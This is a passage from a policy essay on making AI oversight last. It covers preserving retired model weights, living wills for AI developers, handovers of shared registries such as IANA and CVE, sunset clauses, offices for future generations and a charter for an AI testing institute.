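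Keeping a model's weights is also different from keeping the model available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as the company's first to go through the full retirement process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company kept Opus 3 accessible as an exception and has made no similar promise for future models. The cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to how many there are. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, but protecting them from a determined thief is not, and Anthropic has promised more about preserving them than about securing them.

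An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy of the model and split the key among several institutions, much as three parties each held a key to the vault that stored the old kilogram standard. No institution could use or sell the model alone. Each additional copy gives thieves another target, so for the most dangerous models one well-guarded copy may be safer than several.

### Living wills for AI developers

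Banks offer a precedent for planning all this in advance. Since the financial crisis of 2008, US law has required the largest banks to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Regulators can reject a plan and impose tighter limits on the bank until it improves. In April 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest US banks inadequate, and the banks had to revise them. A similar plan for an AI developer would need to do at least five things:

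1. List every copy of the weights, including copies on cloud providers' computers.
2. Name a custodian that has already agreed to take them.
3. Keep money in a trust to pay the custodian and the security staff who must stay on.
4. Send incident records and unfinished investigations to a regulator.
5. Decide which services will close and how much notice users will get.

The first item matters because a developer that cannot pay its cloud provider may lose access to its own models. Regulators could also test the plan by asking the custodian to take over one retired model while the company is still solvent.

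The record of living wills is mixed. Writing them pushed banks to simplify their structures and to keep money where a failing subsidiary would need it. But when Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the plan they had ready, because they feared that carrying it out would frighten the markets. Under US law, a living will also does not bind a bankruptcy court.

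The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take control of a failed American bank, often over a weekend, and draw on a fund that banks have paid into. No public body has the power, staff and money to do the same for an AI developer, so a plan would depend on managers who might have lost their jobs and on a judge who must protect creditors. A legislature would have to appoint such a body and give its claim on the developer's model weights priority over creditors' claims, as the Canadian court did for oil wells.

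A large developer should be able to pay for custody easily. If custody and monitoring cost $10 million a year, the $314 million deposit to cover 50 years would be about 0.4% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has to pay under its contracts within a year. A small company might be unable to pay even a tenth of that deposit, so the amount should depend on how dangerous its models are. The developer should pay when it first uses or releases a model. If it waits until it is in financial trouble, the money may already be gone, and a US court can sometimes reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing.

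## Handing shared records and registries to a new operator

Oversight bodies and public registries can fail just as companies can, and a successor must then take over their records without interrupting the people who rely on them. A registry is a shared list that gives each item a unique name or number. Anyone can copy the list, but if two organisations both add to it, they will eventually give the same number to different things. The successor therefore needs the data, the right to make new entries, and users who accept that right.

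An operator and its funders can prepare for a handover in five steps:

1. Separate the resource from its operator. If another body owns the name, the web address and the data, it can replace the operator.
2. Publish the data and the procedures, so that a newcomer can learn the work without the old operator's help.
3. Keep working copies elsewhere. Somebody has to use a copy regularly to be sure that it works.
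4. Write transfer terms into the contract: what triggers a handover, what the old operator must deliver and who pays while both are working.
5. Rehearse the change while the old operator is still there to answer questions.

The people who run the internet's central registry eventually took all five, but it took them 18 years and one serious political fight.

### Internet numbers and names

Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, began keeping the list of assigned numbers in the early 1970s for the network that preceded the internet. He later coordinated blocks of internet addresses, technical codes and the top level of the domain name system under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). US government contracts paid for the work, but engineers followed his decisions mostly because they trusted him.

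The company Network Solutions ran the master copy of the root zone, the file that tells computers where to find .com, .org and every other top-level domain. On 28 January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight other root servers to copy the file from his own machine instead, and they did. White House officials objected. He reversed the change within about a week and described it as a test. Moving the master copy turned out to be technically easy, as long as the server operators were willing to follow.

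Later that year Postel and others set up a non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over the work. Postel died on 16 October 1998, about two weeks after ICANN was incorporated. The handover went ahead despite his death largely because the colleagues who had run IANA with him moved to ICANN, which rented offices in the building where they already worked. Network Solutions could have blocked the handover, and for a year it refused to recognise ICANN's authority. It signed an agreement in November 1999 under pressure from the US Commerce Department.

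The department kept a contract with ICANN and approved every change to the root zone. In March 2014 it offered to give up this role if the internet's users could agree on a plan that did not put governments in charge. They needed two years to agree. In 2016 ICANN and Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, ran the new procedure alongside the old one for 90 days and compared the resulting files.

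Congress came closest to stopping the change, barring the Commerce Department in two successive budgets from spending money on it. Senator Ted Cruz argued that authoritarian governments would gain influence over what people could say online. Supporters replied that ICANN does not control content, and that American control gave those governments an argument for moving the job to the United Nations. Opponents also claimed that the root zone file was federal property, which only Congress can give away. The Government Accountability Office concluded in September 2016 that the file probably was not federal property. Four states sued, but a judge in Texas refused to block the change on 30 September, hours before the contract expired.

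An affiliate of ICANN now does IANA's work. The IANA name and web address belong to a trust set up for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards. The task force and the regional address registries can each end their agreement with ICANN. They could then hire another operator and keep the name, but they would have to agree on the new operator quickly.

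ICANN requires similar preparations from the companies that run newer domain endings. They must regularly deposit their records with an outside agent, and those that applied in 2012 had to guarantee enough money for three years of basic operation. ICANN also keeps emergency operators under contract. If a domain ending stops working for more than four hours in a week, ICANN can move it to one of these operators. It first did this in December 2017 with .wed, after practising on endings that their owners were giving up.

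### The time zone database

Phones and computers work out local time using a database that records when each region has changed its clocks. Arthur David Olson, who worked at the US National Institutes of Health, started it in the 1980s, and Paul Eggert of the University of California, Los Angeles, later did much of the editing. Governments sometimes change their clock rules at a few days' notice, so a copy that nobody maintains soon gives wrong times.

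On 30 September 2011 Astrolabe, a company that sells astrology software, sued Olson and Eggert, claiming copyright in an atlas they had used as a source for historical times. Astrologers need such data to work out exactly when a client was born. Olson closed the public server and the mailing list on 6 October. Eight days later ICANN announced that IANA had taken over the database.

The move was quick because Olson was close to retirement and the maintainers had already drafted a plan for it. The data were also in the public domain, so the new host needed nobody's permission, and many users had copies. Astrolabe might have stopped the move with a court order, but in February 2012 it dropped the case, accepted that nobody owns historical facts and promised not to sue again. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had defended the two men, who would otherwise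 have had to pay to fight a federal lawsuit over a volunteer project.

In the same month, the Internet Engineering Task Force published rules for the database. The Task Force's leaders appoint a coordinator, whom they can replace, and users can appeal the coordinator's decisions. Eggert took the post. In 2021, he merged the records of places whose clocks had matched since 1970. Some users objected and began to publish their own version without the merges. They could do this without winning an appeal because the data was open. But if many users did the same, computers would begin to give different historical times.

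### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Brookhaven National Laboratory opened it in 1971 with seven structures. Its first head, Walter Hamilton, died in 1973, and a colleague at the laboratory took over.

A harder change came in 1998, when the National Science Foundation, the archive's main funder, invited bids to run it. Brookhaven lost to a consortium of Rutgers University, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and a federal standards institute. A losing operator has little reason to help its successor, and Brookhaven's staff knew the quirks of the roughly 10,000 files better than anyone. But they could not have kept the archive going for long without the foundation's money. The two teams overlapped for about nine months, and the consortium took full control in July 1999. It then spent years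 correcting inconsistencies that had built up in the older files.

In 2003 the American consortium joined centres in Britain and Japan to form the Worldwide Protein Data Bank. All the centres accept new structures and distribute the same archive, but only one may write to the master copy, which prevents conflicting versions. Each centre raises its own money, mostly from governments and research charities in its region. If one lost its funding, the others would already have the data, the software and staff who know how to use it, though they would have to process its share of new structures. Journals also help because, no matter who runs the archive, they require researchers to deposit a structure before publishing a paper on it.

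### The CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that companies, researchers and governments know they are discussing the same one. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that works for the US government, created the programme in 1999. More than 530 organisations can now assign numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). MITRE still runs the central system under a contract with one sponsor, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

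On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that the government did not intend to renew its expiring contract. CISA extended it at the last moment. The Record reported that the $57.8 million contract included an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* notes that CISA could use this option without anyone else's agreement. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said afterwards that money had never been short and that the problem was contract administration. If so, a paperwork delay nearly stopped a system that security teams worldwide use every day.

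The existing records were fairly safe because MITRE had published them on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and the CVE Program's *Terms of Use* give MITRE and every numbering authority an irrevocable licence to copy and distribute what contributors submit. A stoppage would instead disrupt new entries. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports more than 67,000 new numbers in 2026 up to 18 September, or over 250 a day. At that rate, a 30-day stoppage would affect more than 7,500 flaws.

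Several groups prepared replacements. On 16 April the CVE Foundation (2025) announced that some of the programme's board members had spent the past year planning to move it to a dedicated non-profit. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised scheme, The Stack reported, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers. If the contract had lapsed, these groups could have issued some numbers, but they might have given the same flaw several different ones.

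The foundation had a plan but did not own the CVE name. MITRE lists the name and logo as its own trademarks, and on 28 April 2025 it applied to register another, according to TrademarkDir's *CVE Trademark*. This may have been ordinary protection against impostors, but MITRE could probably have forced a successor to rename the catalogue, whereas nobody at ICANN could do that to a new operator of IANA.

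CISA also opposed a transfer. In September 2025 its cybersecurity chief, Nick Andersen, warned in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that private bodies would end up "prioritizing shareholder value over national security". The objection does not fit the foundation well, because a charity has no shareholders, but a foundation that depended on donations from software companies might hesitate to publicise their flaws. Board members disputed CISA's claim to lead the programme and told The Record, in *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, that volunteers contribute about 90% of the material. *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a middle course in which governments, charities and industry would jointly fund a successor that kept every existing record and number.

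CVE's funding has since become more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The article's sources believe that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The foundation began to reconsider its plans. But MITRE, which makes the final decisions, has refused to show the new contract even to the board, whose role is mostly advisory. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the contract includes any terms for a handover. The Institute for Security and Technology had already complained that the programme's yearly budget and the status of its intellectual property were not public.

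Two members of Congress tried to give CVE a basis in law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, writes for the security company runZero (2026) that the amendment would make CISA the operating authority, with a board of at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members and could dismiss them only for stated causes. The programme's funding would not expire at the end of the year, and foreign governments could contribute. In June the House voted down the rules for debating the bill, and when its Rules Committee chose amendments again in July, it left this one out.

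The amendment would make CVE harder to abandon but also harder to move, because a transfer away from CISA would probably need another act of Congress. Beardsley wants a board with real authority but worries that overt US control could push other countries to build their own systems. CISA staff welcomed a legal basis for the programme but warned Congress not to define its work too narrowly, because AI is changing how people find flaws.

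Europe is closer to having a working alternative. Government Executive reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began supervising a group of numbering authorities in November 2025 and wants to reach the same level as CISA and MITRE. If the American contract failed again, ENISA could use that experience to take on part of the work. Its own vulnerability database still relies on CVE numbers, so it could not yet replace the central system.

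In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the catalogue's quality. It suggests measuring, among other things, how reliably the system runs and how fast the programme makes decisions, but Mascellino notes that it sets no targets or deadlines. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that CISA could already measure many of these things but does not publish the results. None of the measures Mascellino lists would test whether another operator could take over. O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure after the scare of 2025. More than a year later, the contract is safer, but the programme still depends on one sponsor and one operator.

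### What AI oversight would have to hand over

An AI oversight body holds several kinds of things that a successor would need, and different people could refuse to pass them on.

| What a successor needs | How to prepare | Who could block the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Release it under an open licence | Hardly anyone |
| Secret test questions | Deposit a copy with an outside custodian | The old operator |
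| Public incident database | Publish regular copies and let a separate body own the name | Whoever owns the name |
| Confidential evaluation records | Get the developer's consent in advance | The developer |
| Secure facilities | Let a public body own the site and hire an operator | The owner, or the authority that grants security clearance |
| Trained staff | Offer them jobs and pay for an overlap | The staff themselves |

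Openly released test software is relatively easy to hand over. Other evaluators could keep using Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open testing software, even if ministers closed the institute, though they would need people to maintain it. Some test questions, however, have to stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Those questions need a custodian with instructions on when to release them and to whom.

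Public incident reports are nearly as easy to move. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, began at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, and later moved to a separate non-profit. The database offers copies of its records for download. Confidential reports are harder to move. The incident reports that California's largest developers send to the state are exempt from its public records law. A private successor could not simply collect them, so the legislature would have to name another public body.

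Several incident databases would be safer than one, but somebody has to connect them. Rost describes a similar trade-off in American criminal courts, which use several computer tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. No single failure can affect the whole country, but nobody monitors the tools across states. National AI incident databases could avoid this lack of shared monitoring by using one set of incident numbers, as the European vulnerability database does with CVE.

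Evaluation records are much harder to hand over, because the most useful evidence usually belongs to the developer. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement generally cannot share that evidence without the developer's permission. If the evaluator closed, a developer with something to hide could refuse permission, and nobody outside the company would have access to the evidence. The agreement should name acceptable successors from the start, such as the regulator or any licensed evaluator with adequate security, and require the transfer if the evaluator closes or loses its licence. The developer would have less reason to object before the evaluation, when neither side knows what it will find.

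A successor also has to know that nobody has altered the records. The evaluator can run each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publish the code the day it finishes the file. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different code. The code reveals practically nothing about a long file, so publishing it doesn't break confidentiality. But the codes prove only that the files are unchanged. To repeat a test, a successor would need the exact version of the model, the settings and the scoring rules, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

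The American nuclear weapons laboratories are a useful precedent for secure facilities. The US government owns the site and equipment at Los Alamos and hires a contractor to run it. The University of California ran it alone from 1943 to 2006, and two consortia have run it in turn since then. At each change, most employees went to work for the new contractor in the same buildings. A government could own a secure AI testing centre in the same way and replace its operator without rebuilding the centre. This would give the government considerable power over the operator, so the contract should limit the grounds for replacing the operator.

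Staff are the hardest part to transfer. When a contract passes from one employer to another, British law generally moves employees along with their work and keeps their terms of employment, but they can still leave, and AI developers pay more. The funder could set aside money beforehand for bonuses to staff who stay through an overlap of about six months between the old and new operators.

The body can also test in advance how much it depends on particular people by giving a second team the complete records of a finished evaluation and asking them to reproduce the result without speaking to the first team. Each time the second team gets stuck, they have found something the first team knew but never wrote down.

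## Revising the mandate, ending the institution, and the case against permanence

An oversight body's records are of little use to its successor if the tests in them are outdated or the technology no longer needs a special overseer. The founders of a lasting body therefore have to decide how later staff can update its rules and who may close it.

### Revision cycles and emergency amendments

Many standards committees revise their work on a fixed schedule. ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years, and the US electrical code has a three-year cycle. Minutes from Minnesota's Department of Labor and Industry (2025) list the stages of revising the electrical code: public suggestions, public comments, motions from members and a final decision by a Standards Council. The public could submit suggestions for the 2029 edition from late September 2025, soon after the 2026 edition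 was final, until April 2026. A fixed schedule makes it harder for opponents to postpone a revision indefinitely and lets manufacturers know when to expect new rules.

AI developers release new models much faster than these codes are revised. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about one every three months. At that pace, an AI standard revised as often as the boiler code would have to cover eight releases per edition, and one revised as often as the electrical code would have to cover twelve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, so a standard on a two-year cycle could have gone unrevised in that time.

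The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the electrical code, can change a code between editions by issuing a "tentative interim amendment" if three-quarters of the responsible panel agree that the change is both correct and urgent. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026) on grounding systems took effect on 5 May, 20 days after the Standards Council issued it. The association had approved another amendment to the same edition in August 2025, before it had printed the edition.

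A fast procedure can also loosen a rule. EC&M's *Several New TIAs Proposed for the 2026 NEC* describes a proposal by staff of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association to add an exception to a requirement for the equipment that switches a building to emergency power. The exception may be sensible, but an AI developer could use a similar procedure to weaken a test just before a release. To guard against this, emergency changes could lapse after six months unless the ordinary process confirms them.

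Some rules hardly need revision. UL Standards & Engagement's first standard, on tin-clad fire doors, dates from 1903 and is still active, according to its report *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023). In the first ten months of 2023, the organisation issued or revised 281 others, out of a library of more than 1,700 standards and documents. An AI standards body could likewise keep a rule on record-keeping for decades and replace its test of models' hacking skills every few months.

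### Sunset clauses and outside reviews

Revising a body's rules keeps them current but doesn't settle whether the body should still exist. A sunset clause forces a decision by ending a body or mandate on a set date unless somebody renews it. Texas has applied one to most of its state agencies since 1977, usually with a review about every 12 years. The reviews have led lawmakers to close or merge dozens of agencies.

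The deadline also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor held back a routine bill extending the state's medical licensing board because he wanted a special session on unrelated matters. He got the session, and the board remained in operation.

Frequent renewals add up to a large risk that the body will be ended for reasons unrelated to its work. Suppose that each renewal has a 10% chance of failing for such reasons. A body that needs renewal every two years has only a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of surviving all 25 renewals in 50 years. If it needs renewal every ten years, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five.

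An outside review without an automatic deadline avoids this. Independent experts examine the body every few years and publish their advice, and the body continues unless the legislature votes to close it. A useless body may survive because nobody acts. Keeping a useless small advisory committee does little harm, but accidentally closing the only inspector of a dangerous technology could do far more. An automatic deadline is therefore better suited to that inspector's emergency powers than to the inspector itself.

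### The recombinant DNA committee

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the mid-1970s, when scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create dangerous microbes. The committee advised on safety rules that bound laboratories with NIH funding, and at first it had to review certain experiments. NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 as the work proved safer than many had feared. The committee later held public reviews of proposals to treat patients with gene therapy.

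NIH withdrew the committee's power to approve gene therapy trials in 1997, believing the FDA could do the job. Two years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators then found that researchers in similar trials had failed to report hundreds of serious problems to NIH on time. The committee received a stronger oversight role after his death, which shows that an overseer that looks redundant may become useful again.

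An outside review, the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), advised that the committee examine only cases that were new or beyond the abilities of other reviewers. NIH adopted this limit in 2016, and the committee reviewed only three of the 275 proposals submitted between then and August 2018, according to RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory professionals. NIH ended its reviews of individual trials in April 2019, saying that they duplicated the work of the FDA and local boards.

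The gene therapy researcher James Wilson argued in *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done* that the committee had been essential and that this was the right time for it to end. He knew its work well, but he had also led the institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died. The low number of exceptional cases supports his view. The journalist Melinda Young reported that the national database of gene transfer studies was closed at the same time. That decision is harder to justify, because such a database becomes more useful as the number of trials grows.

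NIH turned the committee into NExTRAC, a broader forum on emerging biotechnologies. NExTRAC's end had little to do with the state of its field. The health department terminated it in June 2025 to cut costs, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a critical report from the consumer group Public Citizen. The department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year.

In September NIH announced in the Federal Register that it was re-establishing the committee, whose members still had a report to finish. They met on 29 September. A news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society described the meeting as the committee's last.

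The charter filed that month, on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, lists a running cost of about $421,000 a year, including staff. Its two-year sunset clause would have let the committee exist until September 2027, but this made little practical difference because the officials who created the committee could close it at any time.

### Three offices for future generations

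Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an office to represent people not yet born. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes each office's powers and what became of it.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent office | 2001–2006, formally abolished in 2010 | 2008–2011, then part of another office | Since 2016 |
| Strongest power | Could take the time needed to assess a bill, which delayed it | Could suspend official measures that harmed the environment, pending a legal review | Can make recommendations that public bodies must answer in public |
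| Staff | Up to 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Main protection | An ordinary law | Election and removal by two-thirds of parliament | An ordinary law |

Israel's commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, worked inside the parliament, the Knesset. His office's stated aim was to bring "a dimension of the future" into the country's laws and regulations (World Future Council, 2016). Shoham could demand information from ministries, propose bills and comment on most legislation outside foreign and security policy. He rarely used his power to delay a bill, because a simple majority could abolish his office, but he did threaten a delay in order to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

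Shoham's commission started 166 legislative initiatives, and 93 succeeded. That is a high rate for so few people, but nobody knows how many would have passed without it. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post vacant, contrary to its own law, and abolished it four years later. A Knesset researcher quoted by FDSD, a British foundation for democracy and sustainable development, cited the cost and members' feeling that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". The budget was only about €400,000 a year, so the second reason was probably more important.

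Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in 2007 to create its ombudsman, after supporters had narrowed the mandate to the environment. Sándor Fülöp became ombudsman in May 2008. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a change to a Budapest development plan and made a factory comply with noise rules. But researchers on the CONVERGE project judged that the office had limited influence on legislation to protect future generations.

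In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to rewrite the constitution. In January 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy with a staff of four in a general human rights office, and could act only with the agreement of the office's head. Fülöp resigned that September. The post still exists, so a count of surviving institutions would not show the change.

The Welsh commissioner monitors how public bodies, currently 56, carry out the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. A body can reject the commissioner's recommendation if it has a good reason or a different plan, but it must publish its response. The Welsh government appoints the commissioner for seven years, controls the office's budget and can dismiss a commissioner who is unfit. The office is therefore much less independent of the government than Fülöp's was before 2012.

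A second commissioner took over the Welsh office in 2023. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and daily decisions but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought. The audit is more informative than the office's own survey, in which all 2,400 participants in its training and events said they knew more afterwards.

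John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, conclude from Israel and Hungary that bodies with decisive powers are at present too partisan to survive an election, and that modest ones should come first. The three offices fit this pattern, but three is a very small sample. The Welsh office also faced an easier test because Labour led the government throughout its first ten years. A weak office is not necessarily a useful one either. Malta's five-member Guardian of Future Generations has a budget of €70,000, and its first members resigned together in 2015 because they felt unable to do the job.

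### The case for representing future people

The philosophers John and MacAskill argue that if humanity lasts as long as a typical species, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and today's decisions will affect them although they cannot vote. They add that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. Some officials lack good information about later effects, some care less about them, and others want to act but face an election first. Voters also hesitate to pay now for a benefit that the next government could cancel, which is another case of the commitment problem.

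Discounting can make distant harm almost disappear from a calculation. If a government discounts harm by 1% a year simply because it comes later, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), when spent reactor fuel will still be dangerous. John and MacAskill would require an impact statement for legislation with long-term effects, without any discount for time alone. The statement would still account for the possibility that a distant effect may never happen.

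John and MacAskill also propose permanent citizens' assemblies and government research institutes similar to the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress defunded. An assembly would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen members, who would serve for about two years and give advice. For the more distant future, they suggest an upper house of parliament that represents only future people. Its members' pensions would depend on how their decisions had turned out decades later. They call this speculative, and it would need measures of success that nobody could manipulate in the meantime.

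*Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* (González-Ricoy, 2020) distinguishes insulating devices, which transfer authority from politicians to independent bodies, from constraining devices, which leave politicians in charge but deter them from breaking rules. An independent inspector of AI models would be an insulating device. Sweden's legal duty on reactor owners to pay into a waste fund works more like a constraining device, although the government can still change the fees. If a law combined both devices, its opponents would have two protections to undo.

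*Designing institutions for future generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016) also distinguishes special bodies for the future from changes that make ordinary institutions more far-sighted. A special office gives the issue a public advocate, but a hostile government can close it in one step. Duties spread over dozens of ordinary bodies are harder to abolish, but they are also easier to neglect, as the Welsh auditor found.

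### Objections to lasting, insulated bodies

Critics worry first that these bodies weaken democracy. A Knesset member complained that the Israeli commission did not properly separate providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad", and so took away part of the members' role. The objection is serious because how much people today should give up for people in the future is not a technical question. The best reply is to leave that choice with elected politicians and give the independent body the power to investigate, publish and demand an answer. Citizens' assemblies can also help. Ireland's assembly recommended a vote on the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in 2018.

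The reply is weaker for a body that can stop a company from releasing an AI model. In that case, the legislature should set the limit on acceptable risk, and the body should decide only whether a given model exceeds it. A legislature that disagrees should be able to change the limit by a public vote, but not order the body to change its finding.

Founders can also make mistakes that later generations have to live with. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and wanted every law to expire after that time. James Madison replied that expiring laws would make property and contracts insecure, and that some debts pay for improvements that mainly benefit later generations. Shai Agmon examines Jefferson's model in the journal issue *Constitutions as Intergenerational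 Contracts*.

A stronger reply for long-horizon risks is that acting too late may restrict future people more than acting too early. A later parliament can repeal a bad safety rule, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are on the internet. This argument supports rules that prevent irreversible harm, provided that later generations can amend them, but it does not justify letting a founder fix a preferred testing method for a century.

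Experts cannot ask future people what they want, and González-Ricoy and Gosseries's book includes a chapter on whether it makes sense to claim to represent them at all. Still, people in 2300 are unlikely to want poisoned groundwater, whatever else they value. Shoham avoided defining future people's interests in detail and tried to keep their range of choices as wide as possible, for example by protecting drinking water and farmland.

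Keeping options open does not settle every case. Sealing nuclear waste deep underground protects future people who may have forgotten about it, but makes the waste harder to recover as fuel. People today still have to choose, and they should publish their reasons so that later generations can reconsider while a change is still possible.

A permanent body may also come to protect itself. Its staff know the subject best and have jobs to lose, so they may exaggerate a danger or look for new tasks when the old one ends. Review by outsiders who cannot work for the body afterwards would partly address this. Guaranteed severance pay or a transfer to another agency would also give staff less reason to resist closure. The recombinant DNA committee lost its original work largely because outsiders had examined whether it was still needed. Its own members might have taken longer to conclude that it was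 not.

### What should be hard to change and what should be easy

A charter can avoid much of the conflict between endurance and flexibility by making some parts harder to change than others. The institution's purpose, its independence and the use of its assets should be hard to change, because a hostile company or minister would want to alter them. Technical thresholds and test methods go out of date, so they should be easy to revise. The clauses below show how such a charter might read for an independent AI testing institute.

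| Part | Example of a clause | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The Institute shall investigate and publish severe risks from advanced AI and from any technology that replaces it." | Four-fifths of the board, in two votes at least three years apart, and a court's consent |
| Independence | "Nobody who received money from an AI developer in the past two years may vote on a finding." | The same |
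| Asset lock | "If the Institute closes, its money and records shall pass to a public or charitable body with the same purpose." | Only a court, and only if no such body exists |
| Threshold | "The Institute shall test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations." | A simple majority to lower it and two-thirds to raise it, after 30 days' public notice |
| Test methods | "The chief scientist shall choose the tests and publish each change with reasons." | The chief scientist, at once, with a yearly outside review |

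The three-year gap between votes on the purpose matters more than the size of the majority. If members serve staggered six-year terms, about half the board will have changed by the second vote, so a group that captured the board would have to keep control of it through that turnover. The purpose is worded broadly enough to avoid the problem of a trust limited to "expert systems", but it still excludes unrelated work, such as promoting a country's AI industry.

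A number such as the training threshold should not have the same protection, because developers regularly find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations (single calculations). If efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Under an unchanged threshold, the institute would no longer have to test a model it once considered dangerous. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission adjust the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new Act.

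A company that could not change the institute's purpose might try to raise the threshold instead. At 10³⁰ operations, the institute might have nothing to test, even though its stated purpose had not changed. Raising the threshold therefore requires a larger majority than lowering it. But strict rules tend to accumulate when they are easier to add than to remove, so the yearly review should also look for tests that the institute can drop.

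Such clauses bind only the institute's board. The legislature could still close the institute, as the Knesset closed its commission. The asset lock would then at least give a successor the money and records to start again, unless the same law overrode the lock too. A legislature would find it harder to take duplicate records that a custodian already held abroad.
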